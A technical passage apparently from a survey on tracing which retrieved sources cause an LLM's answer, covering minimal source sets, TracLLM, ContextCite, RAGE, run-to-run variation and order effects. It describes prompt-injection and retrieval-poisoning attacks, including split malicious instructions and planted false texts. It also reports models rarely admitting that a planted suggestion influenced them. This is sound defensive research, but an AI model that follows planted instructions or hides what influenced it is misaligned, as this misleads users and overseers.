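*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides the texts into groups, scores each group and keeps the K groups with the highest scores, where K is 5 by default. It then splits each of these groups in half and repeats the process until K single texts remain.

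With 200 texts and 20 random orders per round, scoring the groups by Shapley values takes about 1,200 calls, compared with 4,000 for scoring every text directly. The full method averages only the largest 20 percent of each group's contributions, because a text that works only in combination adds nothing in many orders. It also scores each group by removing it and by using it alone, then takes the highest of the three scores.

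The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. In one set, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a long context. In another, they planted five false texts per question in the collection from which the system retrieved 50 texts. The table gives the share of the five reported texts that were malicious, and the average time:

| Method | Instructions in MuSiQue documents | False texts for Natural Questions |
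|---|---|---|
| Each text alone | 94%, 4 s | 87%, 2 s |
| Removing each text | 17%, 192 s | 24%, 33 s |
| Shapley, sampled | 68%, 456 s | 82%, 152 s |
| ContextCite | 72%, 411 s | 83%, 180 s |
| TracLLM | 94%, 404 s | 89%, 144 s |

On the MuSiQue documents, TracLLM was clearly better than sampled Shapley values and ContextCite with a similar amount of computation. With four times as many random orders, sampled Shapley values reached 95 percent but took about 31 minutes per answer, so TracLLM's advantage over them is mostly speed.

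Testing each text alone did nearly as well in about one percent of the time. It worked on these attacks because each malicious text could usually produce the wrong answer by itself. Removing one text at a time did badly because the other copies were still there. Wang and colleagues also split an attack on GPT-4o mini between two texts, one stating that Bob's favourite phrase is "No idea" and the other telling the model to output that phrase. Testing each text alone found only 14 percent of these malicious texts, while TracLLM found 95 percent. An investigator can reasonably start with single texts because this takes so little time, but finding nothing doesn't rule out a combination.

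Wang and colleagues also prove that the search works if the model gives the output exactly when all the texts in some set are present, or exactly when at least one of them is. In either case, the K texts reported include the whole set, as long as K is at least the size of the set. The result therefore applies whether two sources are both needed or either is enough, although the list doesn't show which is the case.

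Many patterns fit neither situation. One is the bridge example, because B is sometimes needed and sometimes not. Another is an answer that depends on three facts, each with two sources. The proof also assumes plain Shapley values and a yes-or-no test of the output, so it doesn't directly cover the modified scores in the experiments.

A list of K texts isn't a minimal set either. When an attacker had planted only one instruction, TracLLM returned five texts, and 24 percent of the reported texts were malicious. If there may be more than K malicious texts, Wang and colleagues suggest removing the K reported texts and repeating the search until the output changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 runs on average. Together, the removed texts are a flipping removal. They usually include some unnecessary texts, which the investigator can try putting back.

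### Combining scores with an exact search

Once the scores have reduced the list to ten sources or fewer, the investigator can test every combination of those. These tests are worth running twice, once with all the other sources absent and once with all of them present, because the results may differ.

In the bridge example, A and B have the highest Shapley values. An exact search over A and B gives the minimal rule {A} when C and D are absent and {A, B} when they are present, so at least one source outside the list affects the answer. A true retention rule has to hold in both searches, but a rule that does may still fail when only some of the remaining sources are present.

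The list should also include sources with strongly negative scores. Keeping only sources with positive scores would exclude D, the source that explains why B matters.

The table compares the methods for *n* sources, assuming that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt:

| Method | Calls to the model | Access to the model | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving blocks of sources | Up to 86 for a pair among 50 | Outputs only | The set is sufficient alone |
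| Greedy deletion, one pass | n + 1 | Outputs only | The set is sufficient alone; if the condition is monotone, it is also a minimal retention rule |
| ddmin | From about log₂ n to the order of n² | Outputs only | The set is sufficient alone, and if it has two or more sources, none can be dropped by itself |
| Removals by size (RAGE) | All removals smaller than the one found, and some of the same size | Outputs only, or attention values for the ordering | No smaller removal changes the answer, if the search finds one before reaching its limit |
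| Hitting sets of known removals | None to calculate, up to 2^(n−s) to confirm a candidate of s sources | Outputs only | No retention rule is smaller than the smallest hitting set; if the list of removals is complete, the minimal hitting sets are the minimal rules |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the original tests | Probability of the original response | None for sets of sources |
| Shapley values, sampled | About n per random order | Outputs or probabilities | None for sets of sources |
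| TracLLM | On the order of K × random orders × log n | Probabilities, or text similarity if these are unavailable | With plain Shapley values, all responsible texts are among the K reported if the model needs all of them or any one of them |

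## Checking that a set survives repeated runs and reordering

The definitions of minimal sets assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same sources. In practice, the answer can change from one run to the next or when the sources appear in a different order. A set that passed every test in a search may therefore fail when someone repeats the tests.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

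Outputs vary between runs mainly because of random sampling. At any temperature above zero, the system draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while at temperature zero it always takes the most probable token. Some services don't let users set the temperature. In tests of 18 models in May 2026, reported in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026), the Anthropic and OpenAI services for reasoning models rejected the setting.

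Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation for one prompt may therefore depend on which other requests share the server. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed only controls sampling. The hardware can also affect the answer, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that users often can't control it.

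*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites measurements in which accuracy on the same questions differed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation significantly affects tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1. The output is therefore most likely to change between runs for combinations of sources that leave the model nearly undecided, which probably include many where the sources conflict.

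Using a model as the judge also adds variation. In the RUBEN paper, Rorseth and colleagues note that randomness in the model or the judge may make rules inconsistent between runs. Rerunning the judge on saved outputs shows how much of the variation comes from the judge.

Each combination T has a success rate p(T), the share of runs in which the output meets the condition. Strictly, a retention rule requires p(T) = 1 for every combination that contains the set, and no finite number of runs can establish that.

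### A rule that rests on 256 combinations

A rule about two of ten sources covers 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Suppose that each combination meets the condition in 99 percent of runs, independently of the others. The probability that all of them pass in one sweep is:

0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.076

A search that runs each combination once would confirm this rule only about 8 percent of the time. For the search to confirm it half the time, each combination would need a success rate of 99.73 percent. For the same average success rate, the chance is lower if the rates vary between combinations. If five combinations succeeded half the time and the other 251 always did, the average would still be 99 percent, but all 256 would pass only 3 percent of the time.

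A chance failure often adds an irrelevant source to the rule. In the road bridge example, {A, B} is the true minimal rule for "names 1932". If {A, B, D} fails once by chance, {A, B} no longer counts as a rule, and the search reports {A, B, C} instead. C, the bus timetable, appears in the rule only because the failed prompt didn't contain it. A chance failure on the full context is worse, because the search stops there and reports no rules.

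A false rule can pass a single sweep by chance. If only one of a set's combinations is unreliable, and it meets the condition in 70 percent of runs, a single sweep will accept the set 70 percent of the time.

### Voting and minimum success rates

One remedy is to run each combination several times and use the majority result. If each combination succeeds in 99 percent of runs, the majority of three runs is a success 99.97 percent of the time for a single combination, and 93 percent of the time for all 256 at once. With five runs, the figure for all 256 rises to 99.7 percent. Three runs take 768 calls and five take 1,280, instead of 256. Rorseth and colleagues used votes of up to ten answers when they compared three models, and counted a tie as a success.

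With majority voting, the claim is that a combination of sources usually produces the output, not that it always does. A combination that succeeds in 60 percent of runs wins a majority vote over five runs 68 percent of the time, yet someone who asks the question once has a 40 percent chance of a different result. That may be acceptable when explaining a typical answer, but not when testing a safeguard. If a model discloses personal data in 40 percent of runs, a vote over five runs will usually classify the combination as safe. Voting also does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

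Another remedy is to state a minimum success rate, as *Anchors* does. For sources, the definition becomes:

precision(S) = average of p(T) over the combinations T that contain S

S is an *approximate rule* if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. Calculating the precision exactly would take too many runs, so Ribeiro and colleagues only require that it reach the threshold with high probability. Their program keeps sampling until the whole confidence interval for the precision lies above or below the threshold, which takes more runs when the precision is close to the threshold.

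The Mono Rule Miner can't search for approximate rules in its present form, because adding a source to an approximate rule may not give another approximate rule. In the bridge example, the model names 1932 in six of the eight combinations that contain A, a precision of 0.75, but in only two of the four that contain both A and D, a precision of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, {A} is an approximate rule and {A, D} isn't, so a search that skips every subset of a failed set would miss {A}. The *Anchors* program works in the other direction, starting with an empty rule and repeatedly adding the condition that gives the highest estimated precision. With a threshold of 0.95, it would add A and then B here.

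An investigator could instead require a 95 percent success rate from each combination, which keeps the property that Mono relies on. But showing that each combination meets this rate with 95 percent confidence takes at least 59 runs per combination, or 15,104 calls for 256 combinations.

### What random tests can establish

Estimating the average takes far fewer calls. As with the pair among the 50 adversarial sources, the investigator tests the rule's two sources with random selections of the others, each included with a probability of one half. If the average failure rate were 1 percent, 300 independent tests would all succeed with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if all 300 succeed, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that the average failure rate is below about 1 percent. In general, *n* tests without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about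 3/n, at the same confidence. This limit is the same for a pair among ten sources as for a pair among 50.

This limits the average failure rate over the sampled combinations, but a single combination could still fail much more often. If one of the 256 combinations always fails and the rest never do, the average failure rate is only 0.4 percent, and 300 random tests have a 31 percent chance of missing that combination. If it is the full context, the rule fails on the prompt the investigator set out to explain. The average also depends on how the investigator draws the combinations. Including each source half the time gives prompts with six sources on average, while the real system may always use ten. The full context therefore needs its own repeated tests.

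With only ten sources, it's better to rerun all 256 combinations than to draw 300 at random. Running every combination will catch any that always fails, and if there are no failures, the average failure rate is at most about 1.2 percent. Random tests are more useful when there are too many combinations to run them all.

If a few tests fail, the investigator can still report an approximate rule along with an upper bound on its average failure rate. For example, if three of 300 random tests fail, that rate is below about 2.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

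### Why the tests need fresh runs

These limits apply only to runs made after the search. A search tries many sets and reports the ones that passed, so it tends to select sets that passed by chance.

If removing sources had no effect but the model gave an unusual answer in 5 percent of runs, RAGE's search through the ten single sources and 45 pairs would still report a flipping removal 94 percent of the time. Running the reduced prompt and the full context 20 more times each would probably expose the mistake, because the unusual answer would be about equally rare with both.

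The search discards any set that fails a run, so every set it keeps has a perfect record. A perfect record in fresh runs is much better evidence that a set survives repetition. The investigator has to turn off the cache for these runs, because it would otherwise return the same outputs that were used to select the set.

Checking minimality also requires fresh runs. The search may have rejected {A} because a single prompt failed. If that failure was due to chance, A may be enough without B.

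### Reordering the sources

A rule is about a set of sources, but a prompt lists them in a particular order. Ten sources can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. A two-source rule covers the 256 combinations of those ten that include both sources. These combinations can be ordered in 8,000,882 ways in total, and a search that keeps the original order tests 256 of them.

In the footbridge example, the rule depends on order because the model repeated the weight limit from whichever source came first. With the guidebook first, {G} was a minimal rule for "gives 60". If the blog comes first, the model answers 25 with the full context, and "gives 60" has no retention rule.

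RAGE searches for the smallest reordering that changes the answer. It measures the similarity of two orders with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of sources:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for the original order and −1 for its exact reverse. RAGE lists every order, sorts the list from most to least similar to the original, and tests each in turn, with the same stopping rule as in its search for removals. Ten sources form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbours, which reverses one pair, gives a tau of 0.96. Nine orders reverse one pair, 44 reverse two and 155 reverse three.

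In the tennis example, Rorseth and colleagues found that moving the ranking by match wins just from first to second place was enough to change the answer from Federer to Djokovic. In another example, the last document names Coco Gauff as the 2023 US Open champion. When they moved that document towards the middle, the model named the 2022 champion, Iga Swiatek. But the model's count of Djokovic's player-of-the-year awards stayed at five in every order they sampled. These are single demonstrations from 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so they don't show how often order matters in current models.

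RAGE's search is slow to reach orders in which a source has moved far. Moving the first of ten sources to the end reverses nine pairs, so RAGE would try at least 16,598 other orders first. Random orders are a better check for such moves. RAGE can also generate these with the Fisher–Yates shuffle, which produces a random order of *k* sources in about *k* steps, without listing all the others.

### Position effects in current models

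On average, position now has a small effect in strong models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and placed the only one containing the answer at five different positions. In English, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Earlier work had found a drop of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. The accuracy of DeepSeek models varied less across positions when they reasoned at length before answering. But the other 19 documents were random and irrelevant, so they contained little that a model could mistake for the right answer.

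Randl and colleagues also found that document position had little effect. Attribution scores were higher for the first documents when they were in the retriever's order, but were spread evenly across positions when the documents were shuffled.

Averages can hide changes in individual answers, because accuracy stays the same if a new order corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), changing the prompt made a Llama model's results on multiple-choice questions much more even across answer positions, reducing the measure of unevenness from 5.56 to 0.81. Yet reordering the options still changed the model's answer to 53 percent of the questions, compared with 55 percent before.

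Paruchuri and colleagues put two to six retrieved documents per question in six orders and recorded whether the answer ever changed. It did for 8 percent of questions with Gemini-Pro 3.1, 11 percent with Claude Opus 4.7 and 26 percent with ChatGPT 5.5. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. As a control, Paruchuri and colleagues also repeated a single order six times, but only with two Gemini models and on other tasks. On those tasks, reordering changed answers substantially more often than repetition did.

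The order of sources can matter a good deal when they contradict each other. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models two web pages for each of 920 yes-or-no health questions, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4 and 25.2 percent of the answers, depending on the model. Average accuracy was 82.5 percent with the correct page first and 71.4 percent with it second. Sampling can't explain the difference, because Han and colleagues directly compared each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. Contradiction isn't the only cause of order effects, since *Rank4Gen* (2026) found that performance varied substantially with order even when every document was relevant.

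A small average effect of source order is not enough reason to skip the reordering test for a single question. An investigator can try every order of the full context when there are five sources or fewer, as *Stable-RAG* (2026) does with the 120 orders of five documents, but has to rely on a sample of orders when there are ten.

### A validation protocol

Suppose a search over ten sources reports {A, B} as a minimal retention rule. The investigator decides on an acceptable failure rate, keeps the output condition and model settings from the search, turns off the cache, and then takes these steps:

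1. Run the full context 59 times in its usual order. If every run succeeds, the failure rate for this prompt is below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.
2. Run each of the 256 combinations that contain A and B once, in the usual order.
3. Take the failed prompt that ruled out {A} and the one that ruled out {B}, and run each ten more times. If either now succeeds nearly every time, the rule may not be minimal.
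4. Run 300 prompts that contain A and B, with a random selection of the other sources and a random order each time.
5. Run every prompt that failed in step 2 or 4 another ten times. If it fails in most of these runs, it is a real exception to the rule. If it rarely fails, the original failure counts towards the average failure rate.

The first four steps take 59 + 256 + 20 + 300 = 635 calls. If 1 percent of the runs in steps 2 and 4 fail, step 5 adds about 56 more. Checking a retention rule therefore takes more calls than finding one, which took about 500 on average with GPT-5 Mini. A model judge could double the total. The investigator can save calls by stopping after step 1 if the full context fails too often. If real exceptions appear only in step 4, the investigator should rerun them with the sources in the retriever's original order. If those runs succeed, the rule still holds, but only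 for that order.

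## Comparing the sets found with documents known to matter

Repeated runs can show that a set of sources keeps producing an answer. Researchers can also test whether the search finds the documents that matter, on questions where those documents are already marked. Rorseth and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper with HotpotQA, which labels two documents as necessary for each question.

### The three-model experiment

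The researchers drew 50 questions at random and paired each with its two necessary documents and three *distractors*, which are documents the dataset labels as not needed for the answer. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions at a temperature of 1.0. The Dual Rule Miner searched for retention rules for "is consistent with the reference answer" and omission rules for "is inconsistent with the reference answer". The researchers ran the analysis with one answer per prompt, then with the majority verdict on two answers, and so on up to ten.

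Based on the labels, a retention rule should contain both necessary documents and an omission rule should contain at least one, as with the ideal model that needs two sources. Of the 32 possible sets, 8 contain both documents and 24 contain at least one. These counts cover all valid rules, including those that are not minimal.

Precision is the share of the rules found that were expected, and recall is the share of the expected rules that the search found. The results were almost mirror images:

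| Type of rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Much lower | Nearly perfect |
| Omission | About 100% | Much lower |

Where the models differed, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close behind and GPT-5 Mini third. Using more answers per prompt hardly changed any of the scores.

### How one habit produces both results

The low precision of the retention rules and the low recall of the omission rules would both follow if a model often answers correctly when at least one necessary document is missing. The next table gives the scores for a single question under five patterns of behaviour. N1 and N2 are the necessary documents, D1 is a distractor, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

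| The model answers correctly with | Retention rules found | Precision | Recall | Omission rules found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both N1 and N2 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 24 | 100% | 100% |
| N1 and either N2 or D1 | 12 | 67% | 100% | 20 | 100% | 83% |
| N1, whatever else is there | 16 | 50% | 100% | 16 | 100% | 67% |
| Any source at all | 31 | 26% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 4% |
| No combination | 0 | undefined | 0% | 32 | 75% | 100% |

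If the model needs only N1, for example, all 16 sets that contain N1 are retention rules. Only eight of them also contain N2, so the precision is 50 percent. An omission rule must then contain N1, so only 16 of the 24 expected omission rules remain.

The fourth row describes a model that answers from trained knowledge and ignores its sources. Only the omission rule that leaves out all five sources survives, because the program records "N/A" for an empty context without running the model. That rule contains both necessary documents, so it counts as expected. The omission precision is therefore 100 percent, even though the model did not use the documents.

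High omission precision is easy to achieve for another reason. An unexpected omission rule contains only distractors, and it holds only if the model answers wrongly when given exactly N1 and N2, and also when given either of them alone. A precision of about 100 percent therefore mainly shows that the models could nearly always answer from the necessary documents.

Omission recall, in contrast, can fall sharply when a model gets one answer right by chance. Suppose a model needs both documents but happens to answer correctly when D1 is its only source. Every omission rule that doesn't contain D1 is then false, which removes 12 of the 24 expected rules. The retention rules stay the same, because {D1} would become one only if every larger combination containing D1 also gave the right answer.

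### What the extra answers show

The flat scores suggest that most of the unexpected rules came from stable behaviour rather than chance. Rorseth and colleagues counted a tie as consistent, so a combination that gives the right answer half the time would pass 50 percent of the time with one answer, 75 percent with two and 50 percent with three. If many combinations had been so evenly balanced, the scores would probably have risen and fallen as the number of answers grew, instead of staying flat.

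However, this is a mild test of voting because there are only five sources. The rule {N1, N2} covers only eight combinations. If each succeeds in 99 percent of runs, all eight pass a single sweep 92 percent of the time. A two-source rule among ten sources covers 256 combinations, and at the same success rate they all pass only 8 percent of the time. Voting could therefore matter much more for ten sources than it did here. Each larger vote also reused the answers from the smaller ones, so the ten sets of scores are not independent.

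### Where the unexpected rules came from

Some distractors contained part of the answer. One question asks whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed earlier. The two necessary documents give the years, 1981 and 1996. But some of the distractors give release dates before 1996 for Beastie Boys songs, which implies that the band already existed by then. The document about The Shins plus any one of these distractors is enough to answer the question. This pair is a correct and useful result, but a search that reports it is marked wrong under the labels. With one such distractor, the scores would be those in the second row of the table. The question also has only two possible answers, so a blind guess would be right half the time.

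Other questions have faulty reference answers. One asks for the birth date of the composer of *Euryanthe*. The first necessary document correctly names Carl Maria von Weber, but the second gives a garbled birth date for Franz Schubert, and the reference answer is "31 January 179719". A model that gave Weber's real birth date would be marked wrong. Another asks which profession Boris Barnet and Baltasar Kormákur share. The reference answer is "film director", but the documents also support "actor".

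These two faults affect the scores differently from the Beastie Boys distractors. When a correct answer is counted as wrong, the search misses an expected retention rule, which lowers recall. Retention recall was nearly perfect, so either these faults were rare in the sample or the models usually gave the answer listed in the dataset.

Rorseth and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found relevant HotpotQA documents labelled as irrelevant, and questions with shortcuts that avoid the intended reasoning.

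Another cause was that the models often guessed correctly instead of returning "N/A". HotpotQA comes from Wikipedia, which these models had probably seen in training. Wrong guesses tended to differ between runs and accounted for much of the variation in the answers.

The paper doesn't say how many unexpected rules each cause explains. An investigator could sort them in three steps:

1. Read the sources in the rule. If they contain enough to work out the answer, the labels are incomplete.
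2. If they don't, run the question with no sources. If the model still answers correctly, it probably used trained knowledge.
3. If it doesn't, rerun the combinations that the rule covers. If some of them now fail, the rule probably passed by chance.

A rule that remains after all three steps is worth examining more closely, because the model may be using the sources in a way a reader wouldn't think of.

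### What agreement with the labels measures

The labels record what a careful reader needs to work out the answer, while the rules record what the model did with each combination of sources, so the two can differ even when the search makes no error. The Dual Rule Miner reports a retention rule only if every combination that contains the set has passed, so any rule it reports is true of the recorded outputs unless the program has a bug.

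Retention precision in this experiment therefore reflects the models and the dataset more than the search. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have scored higher because it returned "N/A" more often when a document was missing, or because it could answer fewer of the questions without the documents. Neither would make its rules more accurate explanations. A model that had learned more of the answers in training could easily score lower. Rorseth and colleagues suggest that future studies could compare models by checking which expected rules hold, which seems a better use of these scores.

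Good agreement with the labels can also be misleading. A program could match perfect labels every time by picking out the documents a reader would need, without ever running the model. If the model had answered from memory, the program would still select those documents, even though they did not explain the answer.

With ten or fewer sources, the investigator can measure the model's behaviour directly by running every combination several times. The resulting table is a better standard than the labels for judging a faster search, such as greedy deletion or halving blocks of sources. If greedy deletion reports {A} but the table shows that {A} isn't a retention rule, the search has made an error, regardless of the labels.

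### Models built to follow a known rule

A program that imitates a model can test a search because the right result is known. In their efficiency experiment, Rorseth and colleagues used an imitation that answers correctly exactly when all the necessary sources are present. They used it to count calls, but it could also check the rules the search finds, since any missing or extra rule would be a fault in the search.

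Such an imitation should include difficult cases, such as the road bridge example, in which one source undoes an answer and another restores it. That case would expose searches that assume a monotone condition. The tester could also make the imitation give a wrong answer in 1 percent of runs and count how often the search then reports a false rule. These tests check the search program thoroughly, but they can't show which patterns real models follow.

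### Invented facts

A real model can't have learned an invented fact in training, so if exactly one source contains the fact, the model can reproduce it only with that source in the prompt or by a lucky guess.

One way to make such facts is to change real ones. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built the 99,094 questions in *Faithfulness-QA* by replacing the answer in a passage with another name or value of the same type. In a passage about Lourdes, for instance, the Virgin Mary appears to "Kiyomori" in 1858 instead of Saint Bernadette. A model's answer then shows whether it followed the passage ("Kiyomori") or used its memory ("Bernadette"). The dataset is mainly for training models to follow their context, but its method also suits a test of minimal sets.

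Suppose one of five sources is the altered Lourdes passage, and no other source contains the name Kiyomori. That source alone should be an omission rule for "does not name Kiyomori", and a search that doesn't report this rule has made an error. Whether the source is also a retention rule for "names Kiyomori" depends on the model, which may not use the passage if it is implausible. So with an invented fact, we know in advance which source is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient.

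Automatic replacement can go wrong. In one example from Ju and colleagues, the expected answer is that the rufiyaa is the currency of Sri Lanka, but the altered passage still names the Maldives. Another passage gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois", which a model could easily recognize as an error. All 200 questions in their quality check passed, but those questions came from only one of the two datasets they altered. Both of these examples come from the other dataset.

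Inventing everything avoids such leftovers. For a question that needs two documents, one could name the designer of an imaginary bridge and the other could give her birthplace. A model that sees only the second document may still guess the answer if it mentions just one birthplace, so that document should list the birthplaces of several engineers. The model then can't tell which is right without the first document.

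### Planted documents

Security researchers plant false or malicious texts among the retrieved documents and check whether a tracing method finds them. They know which texts they planted, but not necessarily which texts caused a particular answer.

A planted text may have no effect. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tested six models with five ways of creating malicious passages. Gemma, an older open model, gave a planted answer in 86 to 95 percent of runs on Natural Questions. GPT-5 Mini did so in 3 to 10 percent of runs across both datasets and declined to answer in 88 to 97 percent. It often guessed in the HotpotQA experiments, so its willingness to guess probably depends on the prompt and on whether the documents conflict. If a model didn't give the planted answer, a search that reports no retention rule for that answer is working correctly.

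A wrong answer can also have a cause other than a planted source. *CiteShade* (2026) studied attacks in which a planted source leads to a wrong answer that cites an innocent source. For every attack that worked through a source's content, deleting sources one at a time showed that the planted source had the most influence whenever the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. But among wrong answers that cited the innocent source, the planted source had the most influence in only 8 of 13 cases for one attack, 2 of 6 for another and 5 of 13 for a third. In 7 of the third attack's 13 cases, the cited source had the most influence, so the citation was accurate.

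The output condition should therefore be "gives the planted answer", not "is wrong". This affects how to read the test by Gerami and colleagues, in which the planted document ranked first for 86 percent of wrong answers. In some of the other 14 percent, the planted document may not have caused the wrong answer, so ranking another document first could have been correct. The planted document was always among the top three of five. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, Gerami and colleagues report that it ranked first 87 percent of the time but in the top two only 85 percent, which is impossible.

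Even the planted answer can appear without the planted text. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model gave the attacker's chosen answer before the attack, after it, and after removing the five texts that TracLLM had reported. Each attack used three malicious instructions or three false texts:

| Dataset | Type of planted text | No attack | Attack | Reported texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
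| MuSiQue | Instructions | 0% | 77% | 3% |
| NarrativeQA | Instructions | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum | Instructions | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | False texts | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | False texts | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS MARCO | False texts | 9% | 39% | 16% |

On HotpotQA, the model gave the chosen wrong answer to 17 percent of the questions without an attack, so up to a quarter of the apparently successful attacks may not have changed the answer. Removing the reported texts brought the rate almost back to that level, which is good evidence that they included the texts that mattered. On MS MARCO, the rate stayed seven points higher than without an attack, so the removal may have missed some false texts or taken out useful documents.

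This removal test doesn't depend on labels, since it compares the model's answers with and without the reported texts. Precision against the planted texts is harder to interpret because TracLLM always reports five texts. With three planted texts, its precision can't exceed 60 percent. For two attacks designed to make a model refuse to answer, TracLLM found every planted text, so its recall was 100 percent and its precision was 60 percent.

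Removing text can also locate the false claim inside a passage. Cui and Liu cover up one passage at a time and rerun the model, then do the same with sentences and shorter pieces of text, until they find a short piece whose removal stops the wrong answer. In their example, a planted note makes the model name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and covering the sentence "Australia's capital is Sydney" has the strongest effect. The method's character-level F1, averaged across the six models, ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. Methods that flag whole passages scored far lower, partly because a short false claim fills only a small part of a passage.

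Tests with planted documents also need honest documents that agree. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across several retrieved documents. At one setting, the method raised a false alarm for 13 percent of ordinary document sets. When at least three honest documents supported the right answer, the rate was 39 percent, and in most of those alarms the word it flagged was the right answer. That test had only 17 questions, but it shows how a method can appear to detect malicious documents when it partly detects agreement.

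### Tests on the newest models

The tests above mostly used small or older models. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) includes much newer ones, although it tests what models say about their answers, not methods that search for minimal sets. It places a suggestion in the prompt, measures whether the suggestion influenced the answer, and checks whether the model attributes its answer to the suggestion. When the suggestion had an influence, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed its answer to it in 10 percent of cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17 percent, and GPT-5.5 in 55 percent. But GPT-5.5 also named it in 23 percent of the cases in which the suggestion had no influence.

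This need not conflict with the finding by Gerami and colleagues that asking a model works nearly as well as their influence score. They asked which document was false, rather than what influenced the answer, and a careful reader can often spot a false document from the documents alone.

The newest models were also hard to influence. On questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, *Did the Model Use That?* found only 16 to 101 influential cases per model. Tests of minimal sets on such models should first run each question several times with the planted document and several times without it, and set aside the questions where the document makes no difference. Those questions can still serve as controls, because any search result that attributes their answers to the planted document is wrong.

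## What a minimal set shows about the model and what it leaves unknown

A minimal set that has passed repeated tests still needs interpreting. In the road bridge example, {A, B} was the only minimal retention rule for "names 1932". This rule doesn't establish that the model took the year from A and B, that it ignored C and D, or that its answer was well supported.

### The claim that the tests support

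The tests support a claim about how one model's output depends on which sources are in the prompt. Given this question and prompt, with sources drawn from A, B, C and D in their usual order, this version of the model names 1932 whenever A and B are both present. Neither A nor B guarantees that answer by itself. If the model's answers vary between runs, the claim should include a failure rate.

This is a causal claim, because the investigator changed the context and observed the output instead of comparing the answer's wording with the sources. It is also narrow, because a new version of the model, a reworded question or a different list of sources requires new tests. Some of the tested prompts may never occur in normal use.

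### When the model could already answer

If the model gives the answer for every combination of sources, including none, the minimal retention rule is empty. A rule that contains a source therefore shows that the model fails to give the answer for at least one combination. It doesn't show that the source supplied information the model lacked.

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, provide evidence that the two do not always go together. They first asked models questions without any documents, and classed a question as easy for a model if it answered correctly. They then added one document to the prompt. The table gives the results for easy questions from TriviaQA with two versions of Gemma 3 27B. The base version was trained only to continue text, and the other was also trained to follow instructions.

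| Document in the prompt | Base: correct | Base: declined | Instruction-tuned: correct | Instruction-tuned: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| Similar to the question but unhelpful | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

The instruction-tuned model could answer these questions unaided, but it almost always declined when the prompt contained a random document. Suppose the retriever returns a relevant document R and a random one X for such a question. The model answers correctly with R, with both documents and with neither, but declines with only X. The minimal retention rule is {R}, but this doesn't establish that the answer came from R, because the empty context is also sufficient. R may only have stopped X from making the model decline.

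One way to tell whether an answer comes from a source or from the model's training is to supply a source that contradicts the training. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" both with and without a passage naming Paris. If the passage names Rome instead, the answer shows whether the model follows the passage or its training.

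One test used 120 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could answer without context. When given a passage edited to support a different answer, the model gave the passage's answer 75 times, its original answer 37 times and something else 8 times. On a second dataset, it gave the passage's answer 94 percent of the time, so how often the model follows a passage depends heavily on the questions and passages.

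Further tests on 113 of the 120 questions showed that the content of the passage mattered. The model followed the edited passage 64 percent of the time, but only 32 percent when its words were in random order. When the context supported both answers, the model kept its original answer in 65 percent of cases and switched in only 7 percent. The model may therefore follow a source that agrees with its trained knowledge rather than one that doesn't. In that case, a retention rule would list only the source, even though trained knowledge also contributed.

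An investigator could try the same thing with the road bridge example by changing 1932 to 1947 in source A. If the model then answers 1947, it can take the year from A. This is good but not conclusive evidence that it did so with the original text. As Yu and colleagues point out, a conflict shows whether the model follows changed evidence, but not where the original answer came from.

In some settings, what a model learned in training contributes very little to its answers. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, gave seven open-weight models facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and other things. When they deleted a fact that the answer depended on, the models answered correctly from their own knowledge in at most 4.7 percent of cases on WebQSP, a set of questions based on web searches.

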